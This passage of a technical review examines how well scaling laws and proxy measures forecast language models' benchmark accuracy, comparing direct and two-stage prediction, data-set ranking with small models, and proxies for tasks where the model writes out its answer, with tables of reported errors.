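The same error in the loss matters much less near chance level. Where this curve is at 30% accuracy, an error of 0.02 changes accuracy by only 0.9 points. Small models are usually on this flat part of the curve, while the model being forecast is often on the steep part, so a flaw in the loss forecast may be barely noticeable until the large model is trained.

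The earlier two-stage prediction example with three small models shows how such a flaw can arise. Its loss forecast of 2.31 assumed a loss floor of 1.80. Loss curves with floors of 1.70 and 1.90 fit the three observed losses almost as well, to within 0.003, and give forecasts of 2.30 and 2.33. The accuracy forecast then ranges from 60% to 64%, even if the curve from loss to accuracy is exactly right.

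The second curve adds its own error. If the two errors are independent, with typical sizes of 3.75 and 3 points, the combined error is typically √(3.75² + 3²), or 4.8 points. The errors can also cancel, as they did on one benchmark in the model-ladder study. Direct prediction avoids the second curve but isn't necessarily more accurate, because its single curve might extrapolate worse than either of the other two.

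### A direct law with two parameters

Krajewski and colleagues propose this formula for direct prediction:

−ln Q = A/C^α

C is training compute, and Q is accuracy rescaled so that chance level is 0 and a perfect score is 1. A and α come from the fit. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and Q approaches 1.

If α is 0.2, for example, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.63. A model series that starts at a rescaled accuracy of 5% would then rise to 15%, 30%, 47%, 62% and 74%. On a four-option test, a rescaled accuracy of 47% corresponds to an actual accuracy of 60%.

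The gains in this series first grow and then shrink. Krajewski and colleagues wanted this S-shape because scores on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag curve upwards at low compute and flatten at high compute, whereas an ordinary power law for accuracy would only flatten. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, their curve is steepest at a rescaled accuracy of 37%, compared with 50% for a logistic curve, and so approaches a perfect score more slowly.

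The tiny models that set the chance levels for this rescaling scored 29% on ARC-Easy and 30% on SciQ, where random guessing would give 25%, and 53% on PIQA, where it would give 50%. On ARC-Challenge they scored 21.5%, below the 25% from guessing. Even a model that has learned almost nothing may give some answers higher probability because of their wording or length.

### The broken power law

The rival formula is a broken power law, which Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2023 for many kinds of AI model:

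Q = a + b × C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

The distance between Q and a follows a power law with exponent c₀ well below the break point d and c₀ + c₁ well above it. The constant f sets how gradually the exponent changes. This curve can follow the data more closely than the simple law because it has six constants instead of two.

This flexibility causes problems when the law is extrapolated beyond the data. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted the broken law to all their runs, the break point was above the compute of their largest model on all twelve benchmarks. The fitted constants also imply that accuracy on ARC-Challenge would never exceed 59%, and that accuracy on GSM8K would pass 100% at about 2×10^23 FLOPs, only about five times the compute of the largest model.

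### Forecasting the larger runs

For the main forecasting test, Krajewski and colleagues fitted both laws to runs with 3×10^18 to 6×10^21 FLOPs and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Their list of experiments shows about ten such runs with the standard 20 tokens per parameter, three of them with identical size and data. In an appendix, they repeated the test with a version of the simple law that has an adjustable ceiling:

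−ln Q = A/C^α + E

The highest possible accuracy is then e^(−E). The table shows the average error on the larger runs, in percentage points. WebQS and TriviaQA consist of factual questions, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and LBPP is a programming test.

| Benchmark | Simple law | Broken law | Simple law with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
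| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| SciQ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| WinoGrande | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| WebQS | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| HumanEval | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| LBPP | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The simple law has a lower average error than the broken law, but each is more accurate on six benchmarks (the broken law's advantage on SciQ is less than 0.1 points). A few large errors, especially on ARC-Easy and GSM8K, raise the broken law's average.

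Adding a ceiling helped most on HellaSwag, where it cut the forecast error from 3.0 points to 0.8. Krajewski and colleagues consider some of the fitted ceilings unlikely to be right, including one of 51% on WebQS, yet the error on WebQS still fell from 1.7 points to 0.3. A curve with the wrong ceiling can be accurate for a model trained with seven times the compute and still be badly wrong for one trained with a thousand times as much.

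### Direct against two-stage prediction

Krajewski and colleagues then compared the two direct laws with two-stage prediction. They used the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer as the proxy and converted it into accuracy with either a straight line or a four-parameter logistic curve.

| Method | Average forecast error | RMSE on fitted runs | R² on fitted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple direct law | 1.5 points | 1.1 points | 0.986 |
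| Broken power law | 2.0 points | 0.7 points | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, straight line | 4.4 points | 2.3 points | 0.943 |
| Two-stage, logistic | 4.7 points | 1.7 points | 0.974 |

The broken law fitted the data most closely but did not give the best forecasts. In both the direct pair and the two-stage pair, the formula with more parameters fitted better but forecast worse. The two-stage forecasts had errors about three times as large as the simple law's.

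The simple law's error is 1.5 points here and 2.0 in the previous table because this comparison covers fewer benchmarks. The errors for both direct laws exactly match their averages over just five of the twelve benchmarks (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag), although the paper describes the figures as averages over all benchmarks. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how well two-stage prediction works on the mathematics, programming or trivia tests.

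On these five benchmarks, the simple law has a lower average error than the broken law only because of ARC-Easy. Without ARC-Easy, the average error would be 1.4 points for the simple law and 1.2 for the broken one. The gap between direct and two-stage prediction is much larger, so it is less likely to depend on a single benchmark.

Krajewski and colleagues write that the two-stage models often fit the training data better than the direct laws but then fail to extrapolate. They show one such case, on ARC-Challenge, where the two-stage logistic fits better than the broken law. However, both two-stage methods have a lower average R² and a higher average RMSE than both direct laws. On average, they fit somewhat worse and forecast much worse.

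They blame compounding errors, which is plausible, but they don't report each step's error separately. The curve that converts log-likelihood to accuracy might have failed on its own. They could check this by applying it to the larger models' actual log-likelihoods, as Bhagia and colleagues did in the model-ladder study.

The test also includes only one proxy, so it can't show which is best for forecasting. Krajewski and colleagues chose log-likelihood on the grounds that all the proxies fitted accuracy about equally well, but proxies with similar fits can give very different forecasts. In the model-ladder study, C4 loss forecast ARC-Challenge accuracy much better than the answer log-probability did. ARC-Challenge is one of the five benchmarks in this test, so two-stage prediction might have done much better with another proxy.

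Other researchers have had more success with an intermediate step. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used the answer's negative log-likelihood to predict CORE, a combined score over many benchmarks. The forecast was accurate for a run with eight times the largest compute used in the fit. This is only one run, and a combined score is easier to predict than a single benchmark.

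Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, used accuracy itself as the intermediate quantity. They grouped questions by difficulty, forecast accuracy on the groups that scaled predictably, and converted the result into a score for the full benchmark. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they report an average error of 1.55% across eight benchmarks. Two-stage prediction can evidently work well when both steps are predictable.

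### How much compute do the small models need?

All these methods fail if the fitted models are too weak. Suppose two models score 30% and 33% on a four-option test, and the second used ten times the compute of the first. The simple law predicts 41% for a model with a hundred times the compute of the second. If the second model had scored one point lower or higher, a difference well within the noise on many benchmarks, the forecast would be 37% or 45%.

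Krajewski and colleagues estimated how much compute the fitted runs must reach before forecasts become reliable. They raised the boundary between fitted and held-out runs from 6×10^19 to 5×10^22 FLOPs and counted a forecast as a success if its average relative error was below 10%. For each method and benchmark, they estimated the boundary at which success became more likely than failure. The simple law generally needed the least compute, followed by the broken law, and the two-stage methods needed much more.

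These thresholds apply only to targets of about the same size. Raising the boundary adds better models to the fit, but it also shortens the extrapolation. The largest model has more than 600 times the compute of any fitted run when the boundary is 6×10^19 FLOPs, and about six times when it is 6×10^21. A developer planning a much larger model would probably need stronger small models than the thresholds suggest.

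The 10% criterion also allows fewer points of error on benchmarks where scores are low. In the main test, the simple law's error of 5.6 points on GSM8K counts as a success because it is 9.7% of the models' accuracy, while its error of 1.5 points on LBPP counts as a failure because scores there are so low that it amounts to 13.4%.

Below the threshold, direct prediction can be as inaccurate as two-stage prediction. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a standard direct law on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions), mostly in cases where the smaller models scored near zero. The law's median error was 21 points.

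### Forecasting with a neural network

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a network instead of a logistic curve. The network learns from past training runs how accuracy tends to change during training. It predicts a model's accuracy after a given amount of further training from the model's accuracies so far, the amount of compute used between those measurements, and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of held-out text.

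The network learned from 144 public training runs covering 24 data sets and six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Each run has results on 66 tasks. The tests used held-out runs, including some with new data, models of up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different architecture. For each test run, the network was given the accuracies from the first 20% of training and predicted the rest.

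The baseline was a logistic curve for each task, fitted to the same 144 runs. The researchers gave these curves the model's true average loss at each later point in training, so all of their error came from predicting accuracy from loss, not from forecasting the loss itself. Their average error was 3.56 points, compared with 1.99 for the network.

The researchers also tried versions of the network with less information. The table shows the average errors on five benchmarks, in percentage points.

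| Benchmark | Logistic curve | Network with past accuracies only | Network with average token probability added | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

About 90% of the improvement over the logistic curve came from the learned predictor and the past accuracies, and about 10% from the individual token probabilities. Adding only the average probability made the forecasts worse on four of these five benchmarks. The individual probabilities therefore contain some useful information that is lost in averaging.

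The logistic curve did not use those early scores. Each task had a single curve for models trained on many different data sets, so the curve could not account for a model that scored unusually well for its loss. A fairer baseline would shift the curve to match each run's first results, which might close much of the gap.

The network's task is also easier than that of most scaling studies. It forecasts the results of a run already under way, at about five times the compute spent so far, so a developer has to complete the first fifth of the large run before getting a forecast. Patel and colleagues tested a similar forecast over a longer range, using the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy after 1.4 million, or about 18 times the compute.

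Forecasts of this kind can still help a developer decide which runs to continue. Given the first fifth of two runs with different training configurations, the network correctly predicted which would end with the higher accuracy 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve. The network also gives a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the true accuracies contained 77.6% of them, so a developer can treat a wide range as a reason to train longer before deciding.

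## Does the link between proxy and accuracy hold when the training data changes?

Evaluation loss is a much less reliable guide to accuracy when models were trained on different data. Two models can have the same loss on a text and still be good at different things. Proxies based on the benchmark's own questions are more reliable, at least when a developer only needs to rank data sets.

### Equal loss, different skills

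*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compares 417-million-parameter Llama models trained on three collections of text: C4, the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu, and a version of the Pile, which mixes many kinds of sources. The researchers measured each model's loss on five general texts and on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The table shows the results after about 8 billion training tokens.

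| Training text | Average loss on five texts | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | ARC-Easy answers | HellaSwag answers | MMLU answers | PIQA answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.90 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 3.29 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 3.76 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 3.32 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.18 |

The models trained on C4 and the Pile have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, but the C4 model is better at predicting the answers on HellaSwag and PIQA, and the Pile model is better on ARC-Easy and MMLU. Averaging the loss over five texts doesn't solve the problem. The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models have the same average loss but very different losses on MMLU answers, and the Pile model has the lowest average loss but the worst results on HellaSwag and PIQA.

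The large gap on MMLU may have little to do with knowledge and come mostly from the format term, which reflects how readily each model writes a letter at all. The evaluation software that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used scores MMLU by letter by default. If they kept that setting, the C4 model typically gave the correct letter a probability of about 0.5% and the FineWeb-Edu model about 11%. A model that always wrote one of the four letters at random would give it 25%.

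When the training data changes, the curve relating loss to accuracy can shift along the loss axis. On a logistic curve that runs from 25% to 100% with a steepness of 10, a shift of 0.1 in loss changes the predicted accuracy at the midpoint by about 17 percentage points. The developer could not detect this shift from the small models if they were all trained on the old data.

### What moves the curve

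Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints to look for the cause of such shifts. They fitted Brandfonbrener and colleagues' loss-to-loss formula, then changed one part of the training setup at a time to see whether the fitted curve moved.

Changing the training data greatly altered the link between loss and benchmark performance. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted it slightly. A new tokenizer usually made a minor difference, and so did replacing Llama with Mamba, which has a very different architecture. Model size, the length of text the model reads at once, and the optimisation settings had almost no effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models trained on the same data to the same loss should do about equally well on benchmarks, however else they differ.

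Changing the training text shifted the average answer loss more than changing the architecture did. Across five benchmarks, switching from Llama to Mamba changed the average answer loss by 0.02 to 0.16 for models of about 420 million parameters. Switching the training text from FineWeb-Edu to C4 changed it by 0.74 for Llama and 0.87 for Mamba.

Architecture matters little on average, but it can matter on a single benchmark. When trained on FineWeb-Edu, the Llama and Mamba models had the same loss on that text (2.90), but their losses on ARC-Easy answers were 5.73 and 5.27. That gap is nearly as large as the one between the Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4.

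Mayilvahanan and colleagues measure loss on the correct answers, not accuracy. Their formula fits a Mamba model's loss on ARC-Challenge well, even though the model's accuracy there never rose above chance. The study is therefore good evidence that one loss predicts another when the training data stays the same, but only indirect evidence about accuracy. They also mention a possible exception to their rule. Other researchers found that gradually adding layers to a model during training changed how perplexity translated into accuracy.

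Lourie and colleagues rely on this rule, which they call the perplexity–capability correspondence, in their 2026 study of small models. They used it to compare two versions of an architecture, both trained on FineWeb-Edu. The versions differ in whether the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, come before or after the main computations. When Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against loss, both versions followed the same trend. They could therefore choose between the versions by checking which one reached a given loss with less compute, without forecasting accuracy. The version with normalisation before the main computations needed less.

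This check depends on the choice of benchmark. The models in the comparison had at most 134 million parameters, and models that small mostly guess on a test like MMLU, so two architectures will get similar scores whatever their losses. The paper therefore recommends tests on which small models already show some skill, such as ARC-Easy.

Lourie and colleagues don't extend the method to choosing training data. They write that changing the data breaks the correspondence, and they leave reliable small-scale data experiments to future work.

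### The choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison

To compare models with different training data, researchers have to measure their losses on a common text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, show that the result can depend on the choice of text. For this analysis, they reused results from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several corpora and tested them on 46 benchmarks.

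Two of those corpora were C4 and RedPajama, a broader collection that includes code. Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted benchmark scores against loss on C4, then against loss on code in 100 programming languages. The table shows which training corpus appeared to give the better score at the same loss. CoQA tests whether a model can answer a series of questions about a passage.

| Benchmark | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
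|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | no difference | C4 |
| CoQA | RedPajama | C4 |

Both columns show the same benchmark scores, and only each model's position on the loss axis changes. Suppose a model trained on C4 and one trained on RedPajama get the same CoQA score. The C4 model has a loss of 2.9 on C4 and 2.0 on code, while the RedPajama model has 3.0 and 1.2. If loss is measured on C4, the RedPajama model reaches that score at a higher loss, so training on RedPajama appears to give a higher score for a given loss. If loss is measured on code, training on C4 appears to do so, simply because a model that has seen little code predicts it badly.

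A developer who picks the training corpus whose model has the lowest loss can choose the wrong one. A model trained on C4, for example, has an advantage when loss is measured on C4 text. No held-out text is neutral between all the candidate corpora, and it is hard to identify in advance which text best matches the benchmark.

### How many benchmarks scale predictably?

Lourie, Hu and Cho also sorted the 46 benchmarks by how scores changed as loss improved. They used six labels:

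| Label | What happens to scores as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | they rise and stay fairly close to the trend |
| Noisy | they rise but vary greatly around the trend |
| Breakthrough | they stay flat, rise abruptly, then level off |
| Inverse | they fall |
| Nonmonotonic | they switch between rising and falling |
| Trendless | they stay flat, or are too noisy to show a trend |

Only 18 of the 46 benchmarks, or 39%, were predictable.

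The labels are informal and have no numerical cut-off. Lourie, Hu and Cho argue that researchers who disagreed about particular cases would also disagree about any formal criterion. They report the R² of Gadre and colleagues' exponential curve for each benchmark, but don't use it to assign the labels. Someone who tolerated more noise would get a figure above 39%.

The breakthrough label matters more. Under it, an S-shaped rise counts against predictability, because Lourie, Hu and Cho consider such curves hard to extrapolate. But most two-stage studies use an S-shaped curve to convert the proxy into accuracy, and Bhagia and colleagues forecast several benchmarks well with one. The 39% is better read as the share of benchmarks on which a simple trend in evaluation loss is visible from the start. It doesn't apply to the answer log-probability or the Brier score, which the study didn't test.

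The figure also depends on the models and the test format. Lourie, Hu and Cho measured the C4 loss of 200 released checkpoints from *DataDecide*, which shares ten benchmarks with Gadre and colleagues' study, and compared the trends. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in *DataDecide*. The two studies used different prompts, architectures and numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre and colleagues' results but none in *DataDecide*, where the checkpoints' losses covered too narrow a range to show one.

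Some irregular results come from software errors. Lourie, Hu and Cho excluded Social IQa from their analysis because the software used in at least some of Gadre and colleagues' experiments marked the wrong answers as correct.

### Why public models seem to follow one line

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier argued for a general link. They compared public models from different developers and found that average benchmark scores rose almost linearly with how well the models compressed text. Compression measures the same thing as evaluation loss, because a program can use a model's next-token probabilities to store text, and better predictions let it use fewer bits. A model with a loss of 0.91 bits per byte can shrink a text to about 11% of its original size, since a byte normally takes eight bits.

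Public models have different training data, so this result seems to contradict the findings above, but two features of the comparison make a close relation more likely. Huang and colleagues used average scores, in which a model's strength on one benchmark can offset a weakness on another. Gadre and colleagues' forecasts were likewise far better for their 17-task average than for single tasks. Public models also differ widely in scale, and larger ones tend to be better at both compression and benchmarks. Over such a wide range, a difference in data that moves one model slightly off the line barely affects the correlation.

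When a developer compares two data sets at the same scale, the one that gives the lower average loss may not give the lower loss on benchmark answers. The Llama model trained on the Pile had a lower average loss than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, but a higher average loss on the benchmark answers (4.68 compared with 4.04).

### Ranking data sets with small models

*DataDecide* directly tests whether experiments with small models can show which training data is better. It trains models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. Some corpora are well-known collections, such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Others are variations made by removing code or Reddit posts from a collection, applying a stricter quality filter, or blending two collections in different proportions.

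The researchers took the 1-billion-parameter models as the target. For every pair of corpora, they asked whether the small models picked the one that gave the higher accuracy at the target size:

decision accuracy = pairs with the correct winner / all pairs

Twenty-five corpora give 300 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right. If there are no ties, Kendall's τ is twice the decision accuracy minus one, so a decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a τ of 0.6.

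Comparing 150-million-parameter models by their average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks identified the correct winner in about 80% of pairs. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter run used about 2% as much compute as a target run.

The researchers also tried eight versions of a scaling law, fitting a curve to each corpus and comparing the forecasts for the target size. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking models of a single size. This is a little surprising, because a ranking at one size doesn't account for a corpus that starts behind and overtakes another as models grow. Such crossings seem to be common in the data, though they are hard to distinguish from noise. Apparently the extrapolation errors hurt the decisions at least as much as the crossings do.

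Decision accuracy can't reach 100% in practice, because the target results are noisy too. For some corpora, the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most benchmarks. Averaging three seeds reduces that to about 1.2 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.6. If two corpora differ by less than this, the larger models' results may rank them in the wrong order. Like rank correlation, decision accuracy gives small and large differences between corpora the same weight.

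### Which proxy picks the right data?

*DataDecide* compares accuracy with four proxies: the probability of the correct answer, the option probability, the margin between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one, and the total probability of all listed answers. The main comparison corrects all of them for length in characters. It includes neither the Brier score nor loss on general text.

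The advantage of raw probabilities (of the correct answer or of all answers) in very small models comes from five of the ten multiple-choice benchmarks. On those five, more compute hardly improved decisions based on raw probabilities, and sometimes made those decisions worse near the target size. On the other five, all the measures performed about equally well and improved together as compute grew.

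The Brier score would probably behave like the option probability, since both get worse when probability moves from the correct answer to a wrong one. If so, it would be a poor choice for very small models on the five benchmarks where the raw probabilities did best.

The results for particular benchmarks differ widely:

| Benchmark | What worked at small scales |
|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | accuracy already gave useful decisions with about 100,000 times less compute than the target |
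| HellaSwag | accuracy was uninformative below a certain compute, and answer probabilities worked much earlier |
| HumanEval and MBPP (programming) | accuracy was little better than guessing, and the probability of the correct answer reached about 80% |
| Two mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K | no proxy did much better than guessing |
| BoolQ | accuracy helped only when it came from partly trained target models |

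Decisions based on answer probabilities were more than 80% correct on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and both programming tests with 0.01% of the target model's compute, roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model.

In mathematics, decision accuracy rose above 80% when the researchers also judged the target models by the probability of the correct answer. The small models could therefore predict which data would make correct solutions more probable, but not which data would lead to more solved problems. Models with 1 billion parameters probably solve so few of these problems that their accuracy ranking is mostly noise.

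*DataDecide* explains part of the variation between benchmarks by noting that a benchmark is useful if its scores differ widely between corpora or change little between seeds. Heineman and colleagues similarly compare a benchmark's signal (how well it separates models) with its noise (how much scores fluctuate late in training). They recommend replacing accuracy with bits per byte on the correct answer where this improves the signal-to-noise ratio. A better ratio makes small-scale comparisons more reliable, but the developer still has to check that a corpus with better bits per byte also gives higher accuracy in larger models.

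### Predicting accuracy from many losses

If one average loss hides a model's particular strengths, a developer can measure many losses and keep them separate. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* extends the logistic curve in this way:

accuracy = C + A/(1 + e^(k₁L₁ + k₂L₂ + … + B))

L₁, L₂ and so on are a model's losses on different held-out texts, and the fit sets the weight (k₁, k₂, …) of each loss. The weights differ by benchmark, so loss on code can count heavily for a programming test and hardly at all for HellaSwag. Each benchmark therefore has its own proxy, the weighted sum of the losses.

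For each benchmark, the method assigns a weight to each of its 200 or more held-out texts, and that many weights can easily fit noise. With the three Llama models in the first table and their five separate losses, a developer could find weights that reproduced any three accuracies. The researchers had many more data points, because every training run provides a series of checkpoints, and they also report low errors on checkpoints outside the fit. But neighbouring checkpoints are very similar, so this is a weaker test than a new training run would be.

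The developer also has to predict the weighted loss for a larger model and a new mixture. The paper proposes

loss = C + Σ Kᵢ/(wᵢ^αᵢ × M^βᵢ)

where M is the model's size and wᵢ is the share of the training mixture that helps with skill i. The skills are hidden quantities that the fit infers from the data. Each has its own exponents, so the best mixture can change as the model grows.

An experiment with a mixture of mathematics and general-knowledge text supports this. The researchers trained a small, a medium and a large model. Going from small to large reduced the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium, and the loss on knowledge text 4.3 times as much. A larger share of the improvement on knowledge text came between the medium and large models, so a developer who chose the mixture using only the small and medium models could undervalue the knowledge text.

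The researchers fitted their law to models with up to 7 billion parameters (150 million active per token), then used it to choose the data for a late training phase of a model with 55 billion parameters (1.2 billion active). The chosen mixture improved benchmark performance by up to 3% over earlier methods and took half the resources to find. This is good evidence that the law can pick a better mixture for a much larger model. But the candidates all combined the same sources in different proportions, so a developer who adds a new kind of text may need to fit the weights again.

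## Which proxy works when the model must write out its answer?

No proxy has proved reliable for every task in which a model writes out its answer. The Brier score needs a list of answer options, and the log-probability of a correct solution depends heavily on its wording. The most promising replacements measure how well a model predicts the steps of an expert's solution, but researchers have tested them on few models and tasks.

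### What changes without answer options

A problem such as "A pen costs 3 dollars. What do 4 pens cost?" lists no answer options, so a scorer can't calculate option probabilities or the usual Brier score. A developer could treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options, which gives a Brier score of 2(1 − p)², where p is the model's pass rate, the probability that it solves the problem. This score doesn't help as a proxy, because the developer has to know p to calculate it.

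We can still compute the answer log-probability if the benchmark includes a worked solution, but many other texts are equally correct. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of one answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a limited amount of probability. The problem grows with the length of the answer. Suppose a strong model solves the pen problem 90% of the time and spreads that probability evenly over 1,000 wordings, so that each has a log-probability of −7.0. A weaker model solves it only 20% of the time but spreads that probability evenly over ten wordings, each with a log-probability of −3.9. If the benchmark's solution is among those ten, the weaker model gets the better score.

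### Counting successes over many attempts

Developers can measure the pass rate directly by having the model attempt each problem many times. Suppose a small model solves each of 100 hard problems with probability 0.1%, and a larger one with probability 1%. With one attempt per problem, the small model would average 0.1 correct answers and the larger one 1, so both would score near zero. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the tenfold difference would be clear.

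OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast of this kind on HumanEval, the programming test. Its formula is

−(average of ln pass rate over the problems) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute, and α and k come from the fit. The direct law for accuracy has nearly the same form, but takes the logarithm after averaging. OpenAI fitted the formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

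Like the average answer log-probability, a mean log pass rate depends most on the hardest problems and doesn't determine the average pass rate. A model with pass rates of 50% and 5% on two problems has a mean log pass rate of about −1.8, and so does a model that passes both 16% of the time, but their average pass rates are 27.5% and 16%. The logarithm of zero is also undefined, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once. This excludes the problems on which small models' results are least informative.

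Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampled answers to each problem until one or two succeeded, up to a limit of about 100,000. They found pass rates of around 0.001% in small models that rose steadily with scale. They then used models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the performance of a 2.4-billion-parameter model, fitting either one curve to the whole test or a separate curve to each problem.

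| Test | Actual pass rate | Forecast, one curve | Forecast, curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first model series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first result, which was off by only 0.05% of the true value, but the per-problem forecast for Emoji Movie was off by 19%. The target model also had only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest fitted model. On five of eight further tasks, performance improved faster than the fitted law allows, so even precise pass rates don't always give a trend that forecasters can extrapolate.

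The main drawback of sampling is the compute it takes, since a model with a pass rate of 0.001% needs about 100,000 attempts for one success. When problems were too hard for the small models, Hu and colleagues estimated the pass rate from the loss on the benchmark's own solution. They warn that loss can't replace sampling altogether, because problems with the same loss can have different pass rates.

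### How far does one reference solution go?

Within a single model family, the probability of a reference solution can work well. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues used checkpoints of eight Pythia models to predict the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. They compared three predictors: training compute, the numbers of parameters and tokens, and the average probability of the reference solutions. All three were about equally accurate for the checkpoint trained with the most compute.

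The formula based on reference solutions was the most stable. On GSM8K, its constants stayed about the same even when Schaeffer and colleagues fitted it only to models with roughly a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. The other two formulas needed models within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the target's compute. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the reference formula was stable only down to about a hundredth of the target's compute. The formula also requires the probability that the target model assigns to the reference solutions, so a developer would have to forecast that probability first.

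Heineman and colleagues also found that replacing the usual scores with the correct answer's bits per byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP.

The results are much worse for unrelated models of similar ability. Van Adrichem and colleagues used loss on reference solutions to rank seven models that solved fewer than 1% of AIME problems, and seven that scored 1.7% to 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. Kendall's τ was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, no better than guessing. The Pythia models differ widely in scale, which probably explains much of the better result for them.

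Loss can also fail to predict the quality of written answers when the training method changes. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that models trained to predict several symbols at once often write better code than ordinary models but have worse bits per byte on held-out code.

### rBridge: weighting the steps of a solution

Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* that benchmark solutions are often a poor choice of text for measuring loss. Some are terse or oddly formatted and look unlike anything in the training data, so a small model's loss on them is noisy. Replacing them with reasoning written by a frontier model reduced a 1-billion-parameter model's loss by an average of 74.7% across five benchmarks.

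Their method, rBridge, also gives each token a weight:

weighted loss = −ln(small model's probability) × weight

The weight is the frontier model's own probability for the token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the pen problem, a frontier model might begin its solution with "Next", "So" or many other words, so whichever it uses gets a low weight. It gives "12" a probability close to 1 after "3 × 4 =", so that token gets a high weight. The weights are at best a rough guide to importance, since a strong model also gives a high probability to unimportant tokens such as a closing bracket.

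Koh and colleagues tested rBridge on six benchmarks, including GSM8K and HumanEval. They compared a 1-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter one at 15 points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. For each measure, they fitted a curve that predicts the large model's accuracy from the small model's score, then tested the curve on points left out of the fit.

| Measured on the small model | Average R² | Average error | Error on GSM8K |
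|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 3.7 points | 5.2 points |
| Loss on the benchmark's solution | 0.49 | 5.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Loss on the frontier model's reasoning | 0.87 | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
| rBridge | 0.87 | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |

Nearly all the improvement came from changing the text, and the weights added very little. The test is also easier than a real forecast, because fitting the curve requires scores from the large model. Both models improve as they train, so the number of training tokens might predict the large model's accuracy well by itself, but Koh and colleagues don't include that baseline.

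A second experiment is closer to the problem a developer faces. Koh and colleagues fitted curves for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on one data mixture, then used a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the large model's scores when trained on another. The predictions were within 1.5 points on four of five benchmarks and 9.7 points too high on CommonsenseQA. The better mixture had the higher predicted score on all five, but two mixtures are limited evidence.

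### Reading an expert's solution

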